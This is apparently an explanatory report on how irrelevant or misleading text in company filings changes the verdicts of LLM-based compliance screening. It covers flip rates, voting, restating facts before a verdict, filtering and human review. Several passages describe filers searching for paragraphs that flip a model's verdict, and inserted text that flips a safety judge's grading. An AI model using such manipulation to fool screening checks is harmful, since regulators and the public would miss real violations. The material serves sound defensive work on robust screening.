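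On the other hand, a system that checks many rules has many chances to make a mistake. If an insertion flips 1% of the individual verdicts on Erste Bank's 36 rules and the flips are independent, at least one verdict changes in

1 − 0.99³⁶ = 30%

of applications. Flips probably cluster in the same documents, which would make the true figure lower, but a flip rate for a single rule still understates how many applications the insertion affects.

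### Filers who adapt

A test with randomly chosen paragraphs assumes that filers ignore the screening model when they write, which was doubtful even before LLMs. *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (NBER, 2020) found that the automated share of downloads of US annual and quarterly reports rose from 39% in 2003 to 78% in 2016, and that companies with many machine readers changed their wording. Marino and colleagues warn that AI developers could likewise try to "game" a compliance model by manipulating their technical documentation.

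If filers look for text that works, the measured flip rate is too low. Suppose a filer tries 20 paragraphs on a public model similar to the regulator's, and each has an independent 1% chance of changing "non-compliant" to "compliant". The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

This figure is probably too high because it assumes independence. Perhaps none of the 20 paragraphs would flip the decision on a clear-cut filing, while several would flip it on a borderline one. A paragraph that works on the public model may also fail on the regulator's. Even so, the filer needs only one paragraph that works, while an average flip rate also counts the ones that don't.

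Recent evidence on what companies do is weaker. *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that companies increasingly write the management discussion in their reports for machines as well as people. *Is AI Coming for your MD&A?* (2025) summarises business professor Keren Bar-Hava's study of 108 such discussions from 27 large US companies between 2021 and 2024. The discussions' tone became more positive even when financial results got worse. The companies may have been trying to score well with software, but they also have reasons to sound positive to human readers, and 27 companies is a small sample.

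Companies can adapt by leaving information out, which an insertion test can't detect. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* found that companies more exposed to AI processing reduced their voluntary disclosures after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Because these disclosures were voluntary, the finding may not apply to mandatory filings.

Some of the ways filers adapt make screening easier. Liu and Liu cite a 2019 study in which companies provided more detailed information after a new rule made disclosures easier for users to process. USTP's *AI-Optimised Reporting* found that ChatGPT's statements about companies were more accurate when it drew on an HTML source. If more filers move from PDF to HTML, fewer conversion errors may reach the model, and tests on older files could overstate the problem. A regulator should therefore repeat its tests on recent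 filings, particularly after announcing that a model will read them.

### From a flip rate to 10,000 filings

The practical effect of a flip rate depends on how many filings break the rule. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 filings, of which 5% violate the rule. That makes 500 violating filings and 9,500 compliant ones. If irrelevant text flips 4% of the correct verdicts on violating filings and 1% of those on compliant filings, the effects are

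additional missed violations: 500 × 0.04 = 20

additional false flags: 9,500 × 0.01 = 95.

Compliant filings flip at only a quarter of the rate of violating ones, but they produce almost five times as many errors because they are 19 times as common. The number of flagged filings rises from 500 to 575, even though 20 real violations are no longer flagged. A supervisor who watched only the total might think the system had become more cautious.

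These figures assume that the model would judge every filing correctly without the irrelevant text. If it caught only 90% of the violations, it would miss 50 even without the text, and the text would make it miss 4% of the other 450, or 18 more. The figures also assume that every filing contains text like the test's, that the text corrects no wrong verdicts, and that the flip rates exclude random changes. If only half the filings contained such text, both effects would be half as large.

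The regulator may not know how many filings violate the rule. If the share were 1% instead of 5%, the same flip rates would cause 4 missed violations and 99 false flags. Even if the share is 5%, sampling error means the number of additional missed violations could be between 12 and 32, based on the confidence interval of 2.4 to 6.4% from the earlier worked example. That interval does not include error from differences between the test and real filings, and this error could be larger.

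## What makes a screening system less sensitive to irrelevant text?

The most promising remedy is to have the model answer a specific question about the relevant facts and then give its verdict with that answer in view. In the experiment on padded company filings, this raised the influence of a risk paragraph in a 128,000-token document from 0.4 to 8.5 percentage points. Telling a safety judge to ignore tone and framing cut its highest flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. Majority voting barely helped, and generic summaries lost the evidence altogether. Remedies that make a model ignore more text can also make it ignore evidence. Most of these results come from related tasks, so they may not carry over fully to document screening.

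### The prompt

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini two prompts that both told it to judge what a reply contained. The longer prompt also warned against claim-adding text, which turned out to be the most effective kind of misleading addition. Despite the warning, this text flipped 58 of 291 correct verdicts. The shorter prompt told the model to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether specific, usable harmful content was present. With this prompt, the same text flipped only five verdicts. The prompts differ in several ways, so it is unclear which wording made the difference.

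The shorter prompt may have led to slightly more false flags. Adding a lecture to harmless replies caused false flags on 2.3% of them under the shorter prompt, compared with 0.4% under the longer one. The 2.3% represents only six replies, so the difference could be due to chance.

A similar prompt for Marlow's plan would limit the question to whether the plan commits the company to reporting serious incidents to the regulator within 15 days. It could include an instruction to ignore general assurances of compliance, but not conditions or exceptions, because those may change the answer.

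A general instruction to be strict works less well. On AIReg-Bench, Marino and colleagues changed the instruction from "rigorous but fair" to "harsh but fair". GPT-4o had been rating compliance 0.46 points too high on average on the five-point scale, and the harsh prompt reduced this to 0.13. But the average size of its errors grew from 0.56 to 0.64 points, and its rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.84 to 0.79. The correlation fell because the harsh prompt changed some scores more than others, which moved the model's ranking of the systems further from the experts' ranking.

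A harsh prompt shifts the log-odds of every filing towards "non-compliant", which widens the margin on violating filings and narrows it on compliant ones. The irrelevant text that causes a flip can still shift the log-odds just as much. A content-only prompt is meant to reduce that second shift.

Including the text of the rule also helps. When Marino and colleagues withheld the relevant article of the AI Act, GPT-4o became more lenient and its average error rose to 0.72 points.

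### Majority voting

A majority vote removes random mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose a model gives the wrong verdict on a filing with probability q each time, independently of its other readings. The majority of three verdicts is wrong with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

Voting reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, but it raises an error rate of 90% to 97.2% because most of the individual verdicts are wrong.

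Taking the majority verdict of three readings does not lower the flip rate if the insertion always flips the same filings, and the results for GPT-4o-mini are close to that case. With the most effective text and the longer prompt, voting lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. If every filing had the same independent 20% chance of a wrong verdict on each reading, voting would have cut the rate to about 10%. The verdict flipped on all three readings in 14.4% of cases, compared with the less than 1% that equal and independent chances would have produced. Voting also made little difference for the most effective comment that made no claim.

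Running the model more times on the same document doesn't make screening less sensitive to irrelevant text. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models stood in for human voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters. Using five runs instead of one therefore left the error about the same for the group that the models represented worst.

Combining different models should help if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. If the errors of K judges have a correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

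K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With five judges and a correlation of 0.8, this is only 1.2 votes. Rewording the input may not help either. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work arguing that varied inputs leave the errors just as correlated.

Voting is more useful when a model's answers vary. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three ratings agreed with human judgments more often than a single rating did. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the majority also beat the best of the three runs. Turning off random sampling made the ratings repeatable but less accurate. In a system with more than two possible verdicts, voting can also help when the right answer gets less than half the votes. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that the right answer only has to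 be more common than any single wrong one. If it isn't, adding votes makes the system more confident in a wrong answer.

Three runs cost about three times as much as one, but the disagreements between them may be more useful than the majority verdict. If a regulator had staff check every split vote, unnoticed flips in the GPT-4o-mini test would fall from 18.2% to 14.4%. That gain is modest, but staff would also learn which cases are difficult for the model.

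### Restating the facts before the verdict

Liu and Liu compared several methods of processing their padded filings. In the most successful method, the model first answered a question about the risk, including the amounts and current status. The software then put this answer just before the investment question and kept the whole filing in the prompt. In another method, the model took notes on each section of the filing and made its recommendation from the notes alone. The table shows the risk paragraph's influence on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, in percentage points, with the padding before the company's own material.

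| Method | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the filing and decide | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Answer a question about the risk, then decide | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Take notes on each section, then decide from the notes | −0.1 | −0.1 |

When the question came first, the risk kept 67% of its short-document influence at full length, compared with 12% when the model read the filing directly. At 128,000 tokens, the risk raised the probability of "sell" for all twelve companies. In complete 10-Ks, the influence of inserted risks rose from −0.4 to 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.9).

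The restatement also quadrupled the paragraph's influence in short documents, so it did more than undo the effect of padding. There is no established correct answer for how much a covenant should affect an investment recommendation, so a larger response isn't necessarily better. The correct response is clearer for a compliance rule, because a promise to report in 30 days should decide the verdict under a 15-day rule.

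Other ways of drawing attention to the paragraph were much less effective. Copying it word for word before the question gave it an influence of only 1.3 points at 128,000 tokens, no more than an irrelevant insertion might produce. Even four copies in the filing had less than a third of the influence of a single copy in a short document.

The restatement did not have to be the model's own to work. With the padding after the filing, the model's own answer produced 5.5 points of influence at 128,000 tokens, and one written by Liu and Liu produced 5.6. An answer by a weaker model produced only 1.3. Liu and Liu suggest that a compact statement of the facts re-enters the model's running summary just before the decision. This doesn't fully explain why a verbatim copy in the same place failed. The versions also differed in wording, structure and accuracy, so it is still unknown what makes a restatement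 work.

Liu and Liu tested more reasoning in only one model, qwen3.8-max, and it did not help. At 128,000 tokens, none of the three effort levels restored the risk's influence on the model. At 2,000 tokens, reasoning reduced the risk's effect on the estimated chance of default from 5.5 points to between 0.7 and 1.9. *ContextLens* (2026), a study of privacy and safety compliance, also found that models with long reasoning did worse on its cases about European data protection law. But reasoning greatly helped the eight-billion-parameter model in the paired-rule test by Sadhu and colleagues, where the cases were short and the hard part was applying the rule. A regulator would have to test the reasoning setting on its own filings.

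### What the extraction misses

The note-taking method failed because the notes omitted the evidence. Liu and Liu found that the risk was missing from the notes in all 24 cases at 2,000 tokens, where the whole document fitted into one section. The model had copied revenue, expenses and cash from the start of the section until it ran out of space. In the complete 10-Ks, the risk was missing from the notes for all twelve companies.

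A method that discards the filing after extraction can't recover relevant text that the extraction missed. If the filing stays in the prompt, the model can still use the original passage. Compliance screening has an advantage here because each rule supplies a specific question. Marlow's screening system can prompt the model with "How soon does the company report serious incidents to the regulator?" instead of requesting a summary. However, the system can still miss a violation that no question covers.

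Extraction can also get the details wrong. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes simple numerical errors from errors about whom a requirement covers or under which conditions it applies. The second kind is harder to notice because the quoted number may be correct. If the model extracted the ten-day deadline from Marlow's contract with its cloud provider, the restatement would put the wrong promise next to the verdict, and the model would probably give it a lot of weight, since it responded as strongly to the researchers' restatement as to its own. The extracted answer should therefore include the exact passage, who must report to whom, and any conditions, so that staff can check it.

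### Filtering the document first

A system can also remove irrelevant text before the main model reads the document. *Halo* (2026) describes a typical design. The software first keeps only the relevant structural parts of the document, such as tables. A cheap model then discards irrelevant pieces, such as the table of contents, and a more expensive model answers the question from what remains.

Filtering can lose useful evidence along with the irrelevant text. *RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on 20 documents from US states about PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick extracted details such as the products a regulation covers and its exceptions. The average score for these details was 0.74 with the full text, 0.71 after an LLM had filtered it and 0.70 after retrieval. Retrieval did help the models identify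 the separate regulations in a document, raising that score from 0.88 to 0.92. Filtering brought no general improvement in accuracy, though the sample is small and the task was extraction rather than a compliance verdict.

The filters most often lost references, dates and the legal status of a document, probably because these appear away from the main provisions. A compliance verdict can depend on these details, for example when a rule applies only from a certain date. Several LLM filters did worse with pieces of text of 1,024 tokens than with 512, and Circi and colleagues suggest that the larger pieces kept irrelevant text next to the relevant passages. But smaller pieces can separate a promise from its exception. Roman and colleagues tried to avoid this by dividing the text where the logical connection between sentences breaks, instead of after a fixed number of words.

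Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how much harm the irrelevant text does. In the earlier two-by-two example, the model flagged 90% of violating filings when they were short, 55% when they were padded, and 5% of filings without the violation. Suppose a filter reduces a padded filing to a short one and keeps the violating passage with probability r. The system then flags a share

0.90r + 0.05(1 − r)

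of the violating filings. If the filter keeps the passage 95% of the time, this is 86%, far better than 55%. The filter is an improvement as long as it keeps the passage at least 59% of the time. For filings that are already short, however, the same filter would lower the rate from 90% to 86%. A regulator could therefore filter only long filings, and measure r separately with filings in which staff have marked the decisive passage.

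### Changing the model

Stronger models are often less sensitive to irrelevant text, but not immune. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added the same harmless padding to answers that judges compared. The measured bias was 0.55 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. This pattern comes from eight judges on one set of questions, so other models may not follow it.

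Training can make the problem worse. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the model relied too heavily on supplied documents when its synthetic long-document training data consisted only of questions about such documents. Its test for this problem pairs factual questions with documents that don't contain the answers and checks whether accuracy falls. Training for compliance screening has to teach a harder distinction, because the model must rely on the filing for its facts while ignoring most of it. Such training can also generalize poorly. Practice with office boilerplate gave Laya little protection against messages that looked like evidence.

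Developers with access to a model's internals can also intervene directly, though a regulator that rents a commercial model can't. Kukreja and colleagues restored more than half of the lost accuracy by stopping the intrusion heads from attending to the added text. They chose these heads once, using simple factual questions, and did not retrain the model. This intervention largely preserved the benefit of helpful context. They also tried a broader one, replacing the output of all the attention heads in the middle layers with their output from a run without added context. This recovered 41 to 90% of the lost support for the right answer, but it also removed 45 to 87% of the benefit of context that contained the answer.

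### Forms and tagged filings

A regulator can also change what companies submit. If Marlow had to enter its reporting deadline in a numeric field, ordinary software could compare 30 with 15 without a language model, and the canteen paragraph could not affect the result. The SEC (2026) already lets companies type some disclosures into web forms that its software converts into structured data. Since 2009, its rules have also required operating companies to mark what each figure in their financial statements represents, using XBRL, a format for labels that software can read.

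Tags make figures easier to extract. *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo) describes a study of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. AI made far fewer mistakes with XBRL than with plain text or HTML, but its error rate with XBRL was still 9.19%. Retrieving tagged data can also be expensive. In a March demonstration by XBRL US (2026), Claude failed to get tagged facts through the SEC's data interfaces, then found and read them in SEC filings, but the processing cost was significant.

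Companies can tag text as well as numbers. XBRL International's *When narrative disclosures become data* (2026) uses audit opinions in Ukrainian annual reports to show how tags let a model find the relevant section directly. The organisation promotes the XBRL tagging format, so it has an interest in such examples. Tags let a model skip the text around a section but not the boilerplate inside it, and a company can put a relevant fact under the wrong tag or leave it untagged.

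A numeric field also can't capture every detail that matters. Marlow's 30 days might begin when staff detect an incident or only when they have confirmed it, and the number in the form might not match the plan. A free-text box for explanations would solve part of this but would again expose the system to irrelevant text.

Length limits are simpler, but they would have to be strict. In the padding experiment, Qwen3.5-9B-Base had lost most of its response to the risk paragraph by 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words. An incident plan could fit within that length, but the median 10-K is about eight times that long. Companies might also move details into appendices or other documents, where a system that reads only the main file would miss them.

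### Human review

Staff can correct a model's mistakes only in the filings they read. *HIRA* (2026), a paper on document classification in regulated industries, describes human review as the slowest and most expensive step, and says its capacity stays fixed however many documents arrive. The regulator therefore has to decide which filings staff should review.

Automatic clearance passes any filing that scores below a fixed threshold. With ranking, staff review the most suspicious filings first and continue for as long as they have time. If irrelevant text lowers every violating filing's score by a similar amount, automatic clearance will miss more violations, but the ranking may hardly change. Liu and Liu's severity test suggests this can happen, since padding reduced the range of the main model's scores much more than its ability to rank risks.

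Ranking gives less protection when only some companies pad their filings. In the earlier log-odds example, heavy padding reduced Marlow's score from 2.5 to −1. A compliant company with a short but vaguely worded plan might score −0.5 and rank above Marlow. Staff could reduce this problem by ranking each filing only against others of similar length. But if they can review only 1,000 of 10,000 filings, the other 9,000 are still effectively cleared.

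Staff should therefore also read some filings that the system would have cleared. In the example with 10,000 filings, irrelevant text caused 20 missed violations among 9,425 cleared filings. If staff read 300 of these filings at random, they would have a 53% chance of finding none of the 20. They would probably find more by also reading filings that are unusually long, received split verdicts on repeated runs, or get a different verdict when software removes the boilerplate. They still need the random sample to estimate how many violations the system misses overall, because the targeted filings are not typical of the rest.
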